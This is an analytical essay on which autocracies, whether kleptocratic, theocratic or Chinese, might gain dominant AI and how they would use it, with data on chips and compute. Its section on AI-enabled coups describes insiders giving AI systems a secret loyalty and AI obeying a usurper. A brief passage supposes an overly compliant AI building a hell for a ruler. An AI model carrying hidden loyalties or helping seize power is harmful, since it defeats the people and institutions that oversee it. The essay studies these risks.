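A ruler with more than he could ever spend might lose interest in other people's property. He might also become generous, because giving would cost him little. Suppose each doubling of his own spending gives him the same extra satisfaction, and each doubling of the total that everyone else receives gives him *w* times as much. If his total income is *R* and he gives away *G*, he maximises ln(*R* − *G*) + *w* ln *G*, so he chooses *G* = *wR*/(1 + *w*).

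If *w* is 0.01, he gives away about 1 percent. If AI made the world economy 100 times larger, that 1 percent would be enough to pay everyone alive today roughly the present average income, about $14,000 a year. A ruler who cared only slightly about other people could therefore leave them no poorer on average than they are now, and make billions of the poorest much better off.

But he would give nothing if *w* were zero, and the behaviour of actual kleptocrats suggests it can be very close to zero. According to the US Justice Department, Obiang's son had an official salary of less than $100,000 but amassed assets worth more than $300 million. They included a $38.5 million private jet. Charities that supply malaria nets and similar aid can save a child's life for roughly $5,000, so the price of the jet could have saved more than 7,000 children. He was already extremely rich, and his money came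 from a country where almost one child in ten died before the age of five.

A kleptocrat who has all the wealth he wants is therefore most likely to fail his subjects through neglect. He would have less reason for cruelty than Mobutu did, because much of a kleptocrat's violence protects his power and income, and AI dominance would secure both. But people who are rich and safe can still be cruel. Saddam Hussein's son Uday had palaces, hundreds of cars and his father's protection, and he had Iraqi footballers tortured for losing matches. A kleptocrat is less dangerous than a fanatic because he has no ideological reason to remake or destroy whole peoples, but his subjects' treatment would still depend entirely on his character and that of his heirs.

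## Do theocracies fix their values permanently?

A kleptocrat's heirs may want quite different things than he did, but in a theocracy each ruler claims to obey the same God as the one before. If the rulers really follow an unchanging law, a theocracy with AI dominance could keep its values for as long as it lasted.

There are three reasons to think theocracies fix their values permanently. First, the sacred text is final. Muslims generally believe that Muhammad was the last prophet, for example, so no later revelation can amend the Quran. Second, the text's authority comes from God, so no parliament or ruler may overrule it. Iran's constitution, as published by the Office of the Supreme Leader, bases the state on God's exclusive right to legislate and the duty to submit to his commands. Third, dissent is a sin and often a crime, so anyone who thinks the rulers are mistaken has a strong reason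 to keep quiet.

All this makes the text's wording very hard to change, but it does much less to fix how people interpret it.

### Who decides what the text means?

The Bible and the Quran both contain rules for the treatment of slaves. Saudi Arabia, which regards the Quran as its constitution, abolished slavery in 1962 without changing the Quran's text. The government argued that Islam had always encouraged believers to free their slaves.

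Religions differ in who can make such a change. In the Catholic Church, the pope and bishops can settle a question for everyone. Sunni Islam has no equivalent, and its scholars often disagree. Shia Muslims, the majority in Iran, traditionally choose a senior jurist and follow his rulings, and most Shia jurists hold that a believer should not begin following one who has died. A central authority can reverse a doctrine quickly but can also suppress other readings, while scattered scholars take longer to agree on a change that none of them can prevent alone.

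### How Iran's rulers put the state first

During the drafting of Iran's constitution in 1979, one participant argued that nobody had to obey a law unless qualified jurists had endorsed it. The drafters gave a Guardian Council of jurists a veto, which, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica, prepared the way for making a supreme jurist the head of the state.

Iran's constitution requires every law to conform to Islam, and the clerics on the Guardian Council judge whether it does (Iran Chamber Society). The Council has six clerics, whom the Supreme Leader appoints, and six lawyers. It also interprets the constitution, by a three-fourths vote (UN Women, *Constitution of the Islamic Republic of Iran 1979, as amended to 1989*).

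Iran Chamber Society's *Article 177* lists the parts of Iran's constitution that cannot be amended, which include the Islamic character of the state, the official religion and the leadership of the jurist. The government's "democratic character" is also on the list, but the clause protects much less democracy than it seems to. In 1991 the Guardian Council interpreted its power to supervise elections as a power to reject candidates, and it has since barred thousands of them.

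The most important reinterpretation came from Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic. In the 1980s the Guardian Council kept blocking laws on land, labour and trade that the government thought it needed. On 1 January 1988 the president, Ali Khamenei, said in a sermon that the government's authority lay within the framework of God's laws. The Los Angeles Times' *Asserting His Authority, Khomeini Rewrites Koran* reports that Khomeini publicly rebuked him a week later.

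Khomeini replied, in Iran Data Portal's *Letter to President Khamenei*, that government is one of the primary laws of Islam and takes precedence over prayer, fasting and the pilgrimage to Mecca. He said a ruler could demolish a mosque that blocked a road. In another translation of the ruling, *Admonition to Ayatollah Khamenei*, the government may also cancel its agreements with the people if they conflict with the interests of the country or of Islam.

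Khomeini reasoned that preserving the Islamic state comes first, because nobody can enforce God's other commands if it collapses. This gave his successors a religious justification for suspending almost any religious rule.

A month later he created the Expediency Council, whose members the Leader appoints. It can approve a law in the interest of the state even if the Guardian Council has found it un-Islamic. It approved a labour law this way in 1990, and in 2003 it gave the families of Christian, Jewish and Zoroastrian victims the same compensation for a killing as Muslim families. Iran therefore has a regular procedure for departing from its jurists' reading of sacred law. Because the procedure works only if the Leader's appointees agree, it protects his authority much better than it protects any particular doctrine.

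### Iran after Ali Khamenei

Ali Khamenei succeeded Khomeini in 1989 and ruled until a US-Israeli strike killed him on 28 February 2026. About a week later the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. Phenomenal World's *War and Succession* (2026) notes that Khomeini had called Islam fundamentally opposed to monarchy and rejected the idea that his own son might succeed him. Few senior clerics openly endorsed Mojtaba. But he had close ties to the Revolutionary Guards, who wanted continuity during the war, and his injury in the strike made him a symbol of sacrifice.

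Who actually rules is less certain. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions. By 5 December, Azizi (2026) judged in *Tehran Games* that Mojtaba was consolidating power, although he had not appeared in public since the strike and communicated only in writing or through deputies. In August, Mojtaba had put Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guards during the Iran–Iraq war, in charge of the Supreme National Security Council. Outsiders can't tell how much control Mojtaba and the Guards have over each other.

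The war has also put pressure on Ali Khamenei's fatwa, or religious ruling, against nuclear weapons. He issued it in the early 2000s, and Iran cited it to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2005. In July 2026, PressTV's *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (2026) still presented it as rooted in the Quran. Then in October the cleric who chairs the council that nominates Friday prayer leaders called for a new nuclear doctrine. In November a senior general said that rulings on the bomb could change with circumstances, but that only qualified jurists could decide this (Goldberg, *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?*, 2026).

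Iran had not formally reversed the ruling by late November. Rezaei said the leaders were still debating it, and President Masoud Pezeshkian continued to support a peaceful programme, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*. But the demand for change clearly came from the war, not from any new discovery in the Quran. The case also shows that interpreting religious doctrine flexibly does not always make it more humane.

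Isfahani (2026), in *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, takes the opposite view of the regime's motives. He is research director of an exile opposition group, and he argues that Iran's leaders count martyrdom as a victory and so have little fear of destruction. He quotes a 1980 sermon in which Ali Khamenei said that God had closed the road of defeat.

The leaders' conduct suggests that they want to survive. For years Khomeini refused to end the war with Iraq, but in July 1988 he accepted a UN ceasefire, which he compared to drinking poison. In 2024 the Supreme National Security Council held back a stricter headscarf law that both parliament and the Guardian Council had approved, apparently because it feared new protests. The Guards have worked hard to keep Mojtaba alive.

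But the desire to survive doesn't explain all of the regime's choices. Iran might have been safer if its leaders had given up their hostility to Israel decades ago, but they never did. Nor did Khomeini's pragmatism make him gentler. He ordered the execution of thousands of political prisoners in the same summer that he accepted the ceasefire.

### Why other religious authorities changed, or didn't

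The Taliban have resisted change more stubbornly since they retook Afghanistan in August 2021. Their education ministry announced that girls' secondary schools would reopen on 23 March 2022, then sent the girls home that morning. The movement's leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, had overruled the ministry from his base in Kandahar. That December the government closed the universities to women too.

Other Muslim authorities read the same scripture differently. The grand imam of Al-Azhar in Cairo, one of the most respected Sunni institutions, said that banning women from university contradicted Islamic law. In January 2025 the Taliban's own deputy foreign minister, Abbas Stanikzai, said publicly that there was no justification for denying girls an education. He reportedly left the country soon afterwards. The ban therefore depends more on Akhundzada's reading and his power to impose it than on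 the text.

The Taliban have backed down when a rule made governing too difficult. In September 2025 provincial officials cut fibre-optic internet connections to prevent immorality, and at the end of the month the whole country lost internet access. Flights stopped and banks could not operate normally. The government restored access after about two days. If an AI had kept the banks and airports working without a public internet, the government would have had much less reason to restore access.

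Saudi Arabia changed faster. In 2016 the government took away the religious police's power to make arrests. Cinemas reopened in 2018 after about 35 years, and that June women gained the right to drive. In 1990 the country's leading cleric had ruled against women driving, but according to the 2017 royal decree allowing it, most senior scholars now saw no religious objection. In 2021 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that the kingdom was not bound to follow any one scholar or school.

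The change came from the prince rather than from a freer religious debate. Oil prices had fallen sharply in 2014, and he wanted the economy to rely less on oil and employ more women. Women's participation in the workforce roughly doubled between 2017 and 2022. He also wanted to stop clerics from obstructing him, and in 2017 his government arrested several prominent ones. In May 2018, weeks before the driving ban ended, it arrested women who had campaigned against the ban. AI could remove the economic reason for employing women, but a ruler who preferred the new rules might keep them anyway.

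The Catholic Church took about a century to reverse itself on religious liberty. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the proposition that everyone is free to profess the religion he thinks true. Pius still ruled part of Italy, and in 1858 his police had taken a six-year-old Jewish boy, Edgardo Mortara, from his parents in Bologna because a servant had secretly baptised him. In 1965 the world's bishops, at the Second Vatican Council, voted 2,308 to 70 to declare that every person has a right to religious freedom.

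By then the Church had lost its state and had come to need such a right itself. Catholics had prospered as a minority in the United States, while communist governments were persecuting them in eastern Europe. The Church had also failed to suppress the argument for religious liberty permanently. The American Jesuit John Courtney Murray stopped publishing on the subject in 1955 on his superiors' orders, but in 1963 he joined the Council as an expert and helped draft the declaration. The bishops presented it as a development of earlier teaching, although a traditionalist minority still believes it contradicts that teaching.

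### What if an AI enforced one reading?

An AI that enforced religious law as it was interpreted on a particular date, and refused all later instructions, would permanently fix a theocracy's values. An AI that obeyed whoever held the office of interpreter would not, because the law could change whenever the interpreter changed his mind.

Most rulers would have a reason to avoid the second design, because it would restrict them too. It would have prevented Khomeini's ruling of 1988 and the Saudi decree on driving. But an old ruler who distrusted his successors might want it because it would restrict them.

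AI enforcement would matter more the longer a theocracy lasted. Suppose each new leader has a 10 percent chance of overturning a particular ruling. The ruling then has a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten successions and a 4 percent chance of surviving 30. If an AI enforced the ruling regardless of what later leaders wanted, the ruling would last as long as the AI did.

AI dominance would weaken most of the causes of change even under the first design. No foreign enemy could threaten the state the way Iraq, Israel and the United States have threatened Iran. The ruler would not need women's labour or a working public internet. If his law applied everywhere, believers could not learn from living under other governments, as Catholics did. He could still change his mind, but he would be under much less pressure to do so.

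Even the second design could not settle everything in advance. A reading from 2026 does not clearly establish whether a digital mind can convert, marry or sin. The AI would become the interpreter, because it would have to extend the old rules to such cases. It could keep a ban on girls' schools permanently, but earlier clerics could not be sure what else it would do in their name.

### Is scripture harder to change than a secular doctrine?

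Secular rulers have claimed the same kind of certainty. Lenin wrote that Marxist doctrine was all-powerful because it was true, and the Khmer Rouge had a slogan that the party could not make mistakes. Unamendable clauses also exist outside theocracies. Germany's constitution, for example, has one that protects human dignity and democracy.

Scripture does have one advantage in lasting, because living people cannot check its promise of paradise after death. Communists promised abundance on earth, and hungry people could see that it had not come. This difference may be part of the reason that Christianity and Islam have lasted well over a thousand years, while Soviet communism lasted 74 years.

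A secular party usually has more control over its doctrine than a theocracy does. In 1981 the Chinese Communist Party declared that Mao had made grave mistakes, but it kept "Mao Zedong Thought" as a guiding principle and reinterpreted it as something much less radical. In January 2024 Kim Jong Un abandoned peaceful reunification with South Korea, a central aim of his father and grandfather, and North Korea had no independent body of scholars that could object.

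Religious rulers seldom have a monopoly on interpreting scripture. Senior Shia clerics in Najaf, Iraq, are independent of Iran's supreme leader, and Al-Azhar in Egypt is independent of the Taliban's. These outside authorities make it harder for a ruler to impose a new reading, but they also preserve alternatives to his own. A ruler with AI dominance could silence them, and he would then control scripture much as Kim controls North Korean doctrine. Whether anyone could still disagree with the ruler would matter more than whether the doctrine was religious or secular.

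### Who wants eternal punishment?

A permanent religious dictatorship would be far worse if its ruler wanted to punish people forever. Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about such punishment and kept the 1,084 responses that met their data-quality standards.

Participants met the strictest measure if they agreed that people should create hell if it did not exist, chose "forever" from 11 possible durations of punishment, and said that at least 1 percent of people deserved unbearable pain forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent met it, compared with 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. When the statement was instead that they themselves would create a system of endless pain, the figures were 7 to 11 percent in the first three countries and 16 to 23 percent in the other three.

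The countries do not divide by how religious they are. Most of the British and Chinese participants were atheists or agnostics, but Britain was in the lower group with Pakistan and China was in the higher group with Saudi Arabia. Over 90 percent of Pakistanis in the World Values Survey said that religion is always right when it conflicts with science, so many people can evidently be certain of their religion without wanting to build a hell.

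The quality of the data is in dispute. One reader noticed a table in which a quarter of Chinese participants seemed to think that at least 58 percent of humanity deserved eternal pain. The table included people who had failed the quality checks, and the figure fell to 10 percent without them. The reader replied that if so many Chinese participants had answered carelessly, the remaining answers might be less reliable too.

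Clare Harris, who analysed the survey, answered that random clicking would seldom satisfy the strict measure. Three of the seven levels of agreement count, and only one of the 11 durations does, so a random clicker would qualify at most about 4 percent of the time (3/7 × 1/11). But someone who habitually agrees and picks the last option on every list would qualify, because the duration that counts, "forever", came last.

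Harris also reported similar results when she included everyone who had failed the checks, almost two-thirds of the sample. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If those people had clicked at random, they should have pulled the figures down towards 4 percent. Many of them must have either meant their answers or been careless in a more regular way, which the checks might not always detect.

The participants were also paid to take the survey online, so some may have rushed through it, and answering a strange hypothetical question didn't commit them to anything. The survey is fair evidence that more than a few fanatics wish for endless punishment, but weak evidence of how many people would act on that wish. It didn't cover Iran or Afghanistan, and it can't show what the rulers of a theocracy want.

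### Could a theocratic future be worse than no future?

An empty world contains neither happiness nor suffering, so its value is zero by most measures. Ordinary religious oppression would probably not make a future worse than an empty one. Afghan women have lost a great deal, but few people would say it would be better if nobody lived in Afghanistan.

Endless torture could make the world worse than an empty one. Suppose a share *f* of the population suffers, and each victim's suffering is *k* times as bad as an ordinary life is good. The world is then worse than an empty one if *fk* is greater than 1 − *f*. If *k* is 1,000, one victim per thousand people is enough. People disagree greatly about *k*, and some would say no amount of happiness could make up for such suffering.

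A theocracy would have to go through several steps to create a technological hell:

1. **It gains AI dominance.** This is unlikely for the regimes most committed to religious rule, since Iran and Afghanistan together produce less than 1 percent of the world's output. A believer might also gain control of a more advanced country's AI.
2. **Its ruler wants some people to suffer for ever.** A ruler whom nobody could resist would not need torture to make people obey, so he would have to want the suffering for its own sake. The survey makes this less far-fetched than it sounds, though secular rulers might want it too.
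3. **He decides that humans should inflict it.** This is probably the least likely step. Mainstream Christianity and Islam reserve judgement after death for God, so building a hell would be blasphemy, and Althaus and his co-authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed it. But some fanatics try to make prophecies come true. Islamic State fought for the unimportant Syrian town of Dabiq because a prophecy placed a final battle there. An AI that was too eager to please might also build the afterlife that its user expected to see.
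4. **Nobody stops him.** This is quite likely if he has reached the third step with AI dominance, unless the AI itself refuses.

The whole sequence is unlikely, but the harm could be large enough to affect the expected value. Suppose a theocracy with AI dominance has a 99 percent chance of producing a world where everyone has a good life, worth 1 per person, and a 1 percent chance of producing one where 10 percent of people suffer and *k* is 1,000, worth about −99 per person. The expected value is then close to zero. Nobody knows whether the real chance of the bad outcome is nearer to one in a hundred or one in a million, and at one in a million it would hardly change the average.

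Permanently fixing the current mainstream reading of the religion would reduce this risk, because that reading forbids humans from creating a hell. The danger would come from a ruler who was free to reinterpret his religion and had nobody to tell him he was wrong.

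## Which autocracies could realistically come to dominate AI?

A regime's character matters to the rest of the world mainly if it has some chance of controlling dominant AI. Iran and Afghanistan have very little chance. China has a much better chance than any other existing autocracy, but it would have to overtake the United States with far less computing power. A new autocracy could also arise in the United States if someone used AI to seize power.

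### Using, building and dominating

Nearly every government can already use strong AI, either by renting access to a model or by downloading one with *open weights*, meaning the developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone with enough chips can run it. That is enough to search citizens' messages or camera footage. Building a frontier model, one that rivals the best in the world, is much harder. Dominance is harder still, because it depends on how far behind everyone else is.

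To dominate AI, a state needs advanced chips, plenty of electricity and researchers who can train models. It also needs data centres under its own control, since a foreign host can shut down those on its territory, and enough security to stop rivals from stealing or sabotaging its best systems.

Buying chips abroad is not enough in the long run. If a state has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power when its supplier cuts it off, and the world total then doubles every year, its share falls to about 1 percent after three years, even if all its chips still work. To avoid this, it needs its own chip factories and the machines that equip them. The United States also relies on foreign suppliers, but they are in friendly countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.

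### How far behind is China?

Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

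Some comparisons make China look closer. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01 (2026), reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, although Moonshot chose those tests.

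The state-owned newspaper China Daily wrote in October that the best Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind their American rivals, the smallest gap on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). In November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the lag could grow to nine months. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a small percentage gap can still be a useful lead. On Epoch's index, open-weight models lag by four months, or 8 points. A leading model scores around 150, so that lag is only about 5 percent.

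Comparisons of public models also leave out systems that American companies don't release publicly. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A Chinese company that matched the best public American model might still be well behind the best private one.

### China's shortage of chips

China's main weakness is computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, produces 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

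Chinese companies can use more chips than Huawei makes, because they also have access to American ones. Some bought American chips legally, some use smuggled ones, and others rent them in foreign data centres. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the capacity in Epoch's list of large AI computing clusters and China about 15 percent, though the list covered only a fraction of the world's clusters. Anthropic cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its export controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

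The American government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but the policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers in return for giving the government a quarter of the revenue. As of May 2026 the rules covered chip sales but not remote access to chips. According to reports that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. American prosecutors have also charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

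Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It competes with Chinese companies, and it wants the government to restrict their access to chips and stop them from *distilling* its models, which means training their own models on the outputs. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma. But Chinese companies would have little reason to smuggle chips or train their models abroad if they had enough good chips at home. Chinese experts have also been cautious. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the head of development for Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated a chance of under 20 percent that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

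China also has advantages. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has excellent researchers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. That makes China less dependent on any single company, but its companies have to share a limited supply of chips.

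China's chip shortage may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which had yet to produce working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A war over Taiwan could narrow the gap with the United States sooner, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. But a war would hurt China too, and the United States would still have the chips it had already installed.

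China can therefore build models close to the frontier, but it is not on course to dominate AI. Its best chance would come if the United States slowed down, lost its chip supply or let a rival steal its best systems.

### The Gulf monarchies

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and ambitious plans. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, as part of a project with OpenAI and other American companies. Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, aims for about 6 gigawatts by 2034.

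The US government approved far fewer chips than the plans call for. In November 2025 it allowed Humain and G42, the Emirati company building the Abu Dhabi campus, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, just over 1 percent of the campus's planned capacity.

The United States controls more than the number of chips. American companies are due to run much of the Abu Dhabi campus, and the licences came with security and reporting requirements. G42 removed Huawei equipment to satisfy Washington before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024. Both countries also rely on American protection, and their data centres are within range of Iranian missiles.

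The UAE has trained respectable models, such as the Falcon series, but neither country has a research community like America's or China's. They could become important hosts and very capable users of other people's AI. To dominate AI, they would have to escape their suppliers' control without losing access to chips, which seems unlikely while the suppliers can stop selling new ones.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

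Russia has no prospect of leading in AI, though it can use AI to kill in Ukraine. It has good mathematicians and two companies, Sberbank and Yandex, that build language models mainly for Russian speakers. But sanctions have cut off legal supplies of advanced chips since 2022, and the digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists left the country that year.

Iran has talented engineers too, but it has suffered years of sanctions, power cuts severe enough to close offices and schools, and now a war with the United States and Israel. North Korea has even less electricity. Its main strength is theft. In February 2025, its hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. North Korea could rent a lot of computing power with that much money if it found a willing supplier.

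### Does cheaper training help latecomers?

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published data suggesting that frontier models need less compute than many people thought (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

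An H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 25,000 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in about four months. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost around $140 million, less than a tenth of what North Korea stole from Bybit. The 35,000 GB300s that the United States approved for G42 could do the same work in about five weeks.

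Citing Kaplan's figures, backslashN (2026) suggested in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters might no longer work. Another user replied that the strongest models probably used more compute than Kaplan's limit, since Kaplan wrote only about "most" of them.

But the cost of one training run excludes most of what a successful model requires. A company first has to run many experiments to find out which methods work, and afterwards it needs chips to run the model. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

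More efficient training helps lagging countries build dangerous AI systems more than it helps them dominate AI, because the leader benefits too. Suppose the United States has 11 units of compute and China has one, and a new method makes each unit ten times as useful. The United States now has the equivalent of 110 units and China has ten, so the ratio is unchanged. China can build a dangerous hacking system sooner, but it is no closer to overtaking the United States.

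New training methods may widen the gap between leaders and latecomers. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a method makes small runs only 1.1 times as efficient but very large ones four times as efficient, so a latecomer with smaller runs could copy the method and still gain less from it.

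How much does compute speed up the search for better methods? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With equal labour and 11 times the compute, the United States would make progress 2.9 times as fast as China (11^0.45). But if AI systems did all the research, labour would depend on compute too, because running more AI researchers takes more chips. The American advantage would then approach a factor of 11. The exponents are only one analyst's estimate, but automating research would probably make China's chip shortage more serious.

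Automating AI research could also turn a modest lead into a large one. If AI made research ten times faster, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the previous pace. This speedup would favour the United States if it happened soon, and China if it happened after China had moved ahead.

### Wanting the bomb and building it

Some autocrats may want AI dominance much more than others. The closest precedent is nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2012) argue in *Making it Personal*, which covers 1946 to 2009, that personalist dictators have unusually strong reasons to seek such weapons. A dictator who fears a coup hesitates to build a capable army, but he can build a bomb without strengthening his generals. He also has no colleagues who can object to the cost.

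In one list of nuclear programmes, personalist regimes spent 5.4 percent of their years pursuing the bomb, compared with 2.7 percent for all other governments. In a second list, the figures were 7 and 2.1 percent. Slow progress could explain part of this gap, since a failing programme adds more years of pursuit. The study therefore also tested how likely governments were to start a programme. In one version of this test, personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely as others to start one in a given year. However, the lists contain only 17 and 15 starts, and the results of some versions were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

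Many of these programmes failed because the ruler had weakened the institutions he needed. In Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes half-empty nuclear laboratories in Gaddafi's Libya, where some staff stayed away because of the commute and others had second jobs. In Iraq, scientists hid delays and failures from Saddam Hussein, who suspected them but had no one able to check. His programme still came much closer to success than Gaddafi's, because he had only divided his state's institutions and not dismantled them as Gaddafi had.

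In a hypothetical example, a personalist ruler who is 2.5 times as likely as others to start a project but only a third as likely to finish it is slightly less likely to succeed overall (2.5 × ⅓ = 0.83). But some personalist rulers are more competent than this. Stalin had a nuclear bomb by 1949 and Mao by 1964, and Way and Weeks classify both as personalist. They note that one man can dominate a state with a highly developed bureaucracy. Such a ruler is the most worrying case for AI because he has both the desire and the means to dominate it.

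A few nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger enemy, so North Korea gained a great deal by being the ninth country to get them, but being ninth in AI doesn't bring dominance. A dictator may also have more to fear from his AI engineers than from his nuclear scientists, who can't easily use a bomb to replace him. The engineers might secretly make an AI system loyal to themselves, so a suspicious ruler could want dominant AI and still be afraid to let anyone build it.

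### Stolen, open and borrowed models

A regime that can't build a frontier model might steal one. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND described 38 ways to steal a model's weights and judged that protection against the most capable states would take years to develop.

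A state with skilled engineers could also improve a model it stole. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were nearly identical on Anthropic's measure of initial training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on its index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, can make that sort of difference, and the state could apply it to the stolen model.

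Stealing a model still helps most where chips are already plentiful. If China stole the best American model but had a tenth of the compute, it could run about a tenth as many copies. North Korea could run far fewer. The victim could keep improving its own copy, so theft can more easily erase the victim's lead than give the thief one. Theft would matter most if the United States paused for safety reasons and China used the stolen model to continue AI development.

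Open weights are even less useful for gaining a lead, since every rival can download the same models. But they could let Russia or Iran run a far more capable surveillance state than either could build on its own.

A patron state can supply more than a model file, but it will seldom give away its lead. The Soviet Union helped China build nuclear facilities in the 1950s but refused in 1959 to hand over a sample bomb, and China took another five years to test its own. If China supplied Russia or Iran with chips and models today, it would have the same reason to keep the best ones for itself.

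### A seizure of power in the leading democracy

All these latecomers have to catch up with the United States, but someone who seized power there would start with its lead. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could let a very small group take control, even in an established democracy, because the group would no longer need many people to cooperate.

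South Korea showed in December 2024 how much that cooperation matters. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers hesitated or moved slowly, and the 190 members who got inside voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave way about six hours after his announcement. Machines that reliably obeyed him might have cleared the building before the vote.

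Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to him. People inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which would then spread to every ministry and military unit that used them. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion and planning while everyone else had weaker ones.

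Precautions against criminals and foreign rivals can make a domestic takeover easier. Limiting access to Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding software flaws, kept it from criminals and hostile states. But if companies routinely restricted their strongest models, a few insiders would have capabilities that nobody outside could match. Similarly, the 12-to-24-month American lead that Anthropic wants would reduce the chance of Chinese dominance but leave no foreign rival able to resist someone who took over the United States. Such a lead would help protect democracy only if Americans used the time to build safeguards against a coup.

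A usurper in the United States would face obstacles that Yoon did not, including 50 state governments and several competing AI companies. Nobody can say with confidence how well these would stop someone with AI far better than today's. If the usurper succeeded, the regime would probably be personalist, since a small group that didn't need a party or an army would have little reason to share power with one. Its aims are much harder to predict than those of China's rulers, who have a long record. An American usurper might be a president, a general or a company executive, and might want wealth, glory or the triumph of some doctrine.

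### How personalist is Xi's China?

China is the existing autocracy most likely to dominate AI. After Mao, it was the standard example of a civilian autocracy whose insiders could restrain the leader. How to classify it now depends partly on whether insiders can still restrain Xi Jinping, who has led the party since 2012.

The case for calling China personalist is strong. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to two, and the political scientist Susan Shirk described a return to personalistic rule in an essay that year. In 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader and filled the party's top committee with his allies. He has also removed many senior officers. In January 2026 the government announced an investigation of the highest-ranking officer, General Zhang Youxia, who was long thought to be close to Xi. That left only Xi and one other member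 on the commission that controls the armed forces, which had seven members in 2022.

People who doubt this label can point to a party with about 100 million members and a bureaucracy that still promotes competent people and carries out complicated plans. They can also cite Xi's abrupt abandonment of his zero-Covid policy in December 2022, after protests and economic damage. But a change of policy is weak evidence that colleagues can restrain a leader, since Mao retreated from the Great Leap Forward even though no one could remove him.

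Another objection is that China was never as rule-bound as the comparison with Xi assumes. Joseph Torigian, a historian of Soviet and Chinese elite politics, argues that personal prestige and control of the military and police decided the power struggles after Mao more than party rules did. In the 1980s Deng Xiaoping helped bring down two general secretaries, although he did not hold the party's top post himself. On this view, Xi has changed the system less than many think, but the earlier system also offered less protection against a dominant leader than they assume.

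Weeks's test is whether insiders could punish Xi for a disaster. No group has shown since 2022 that it could, so China now looks closer to a "boss" regime than to a "machine". China still differs greatly from Gaddafi's Libya, because Xi has taken control of strong institutions without dismantling them. His aims are harder to classify. The party still wants growth, but Xi has accepted less of it in exchange for security and party control, most visibly when regulators stopped the share sale of Jack Ma's Ant Group in 2020 and then restrained much of the technology industry. "Developmental autocracy" is still the nearest label, though it fits less well than it did under Deng.

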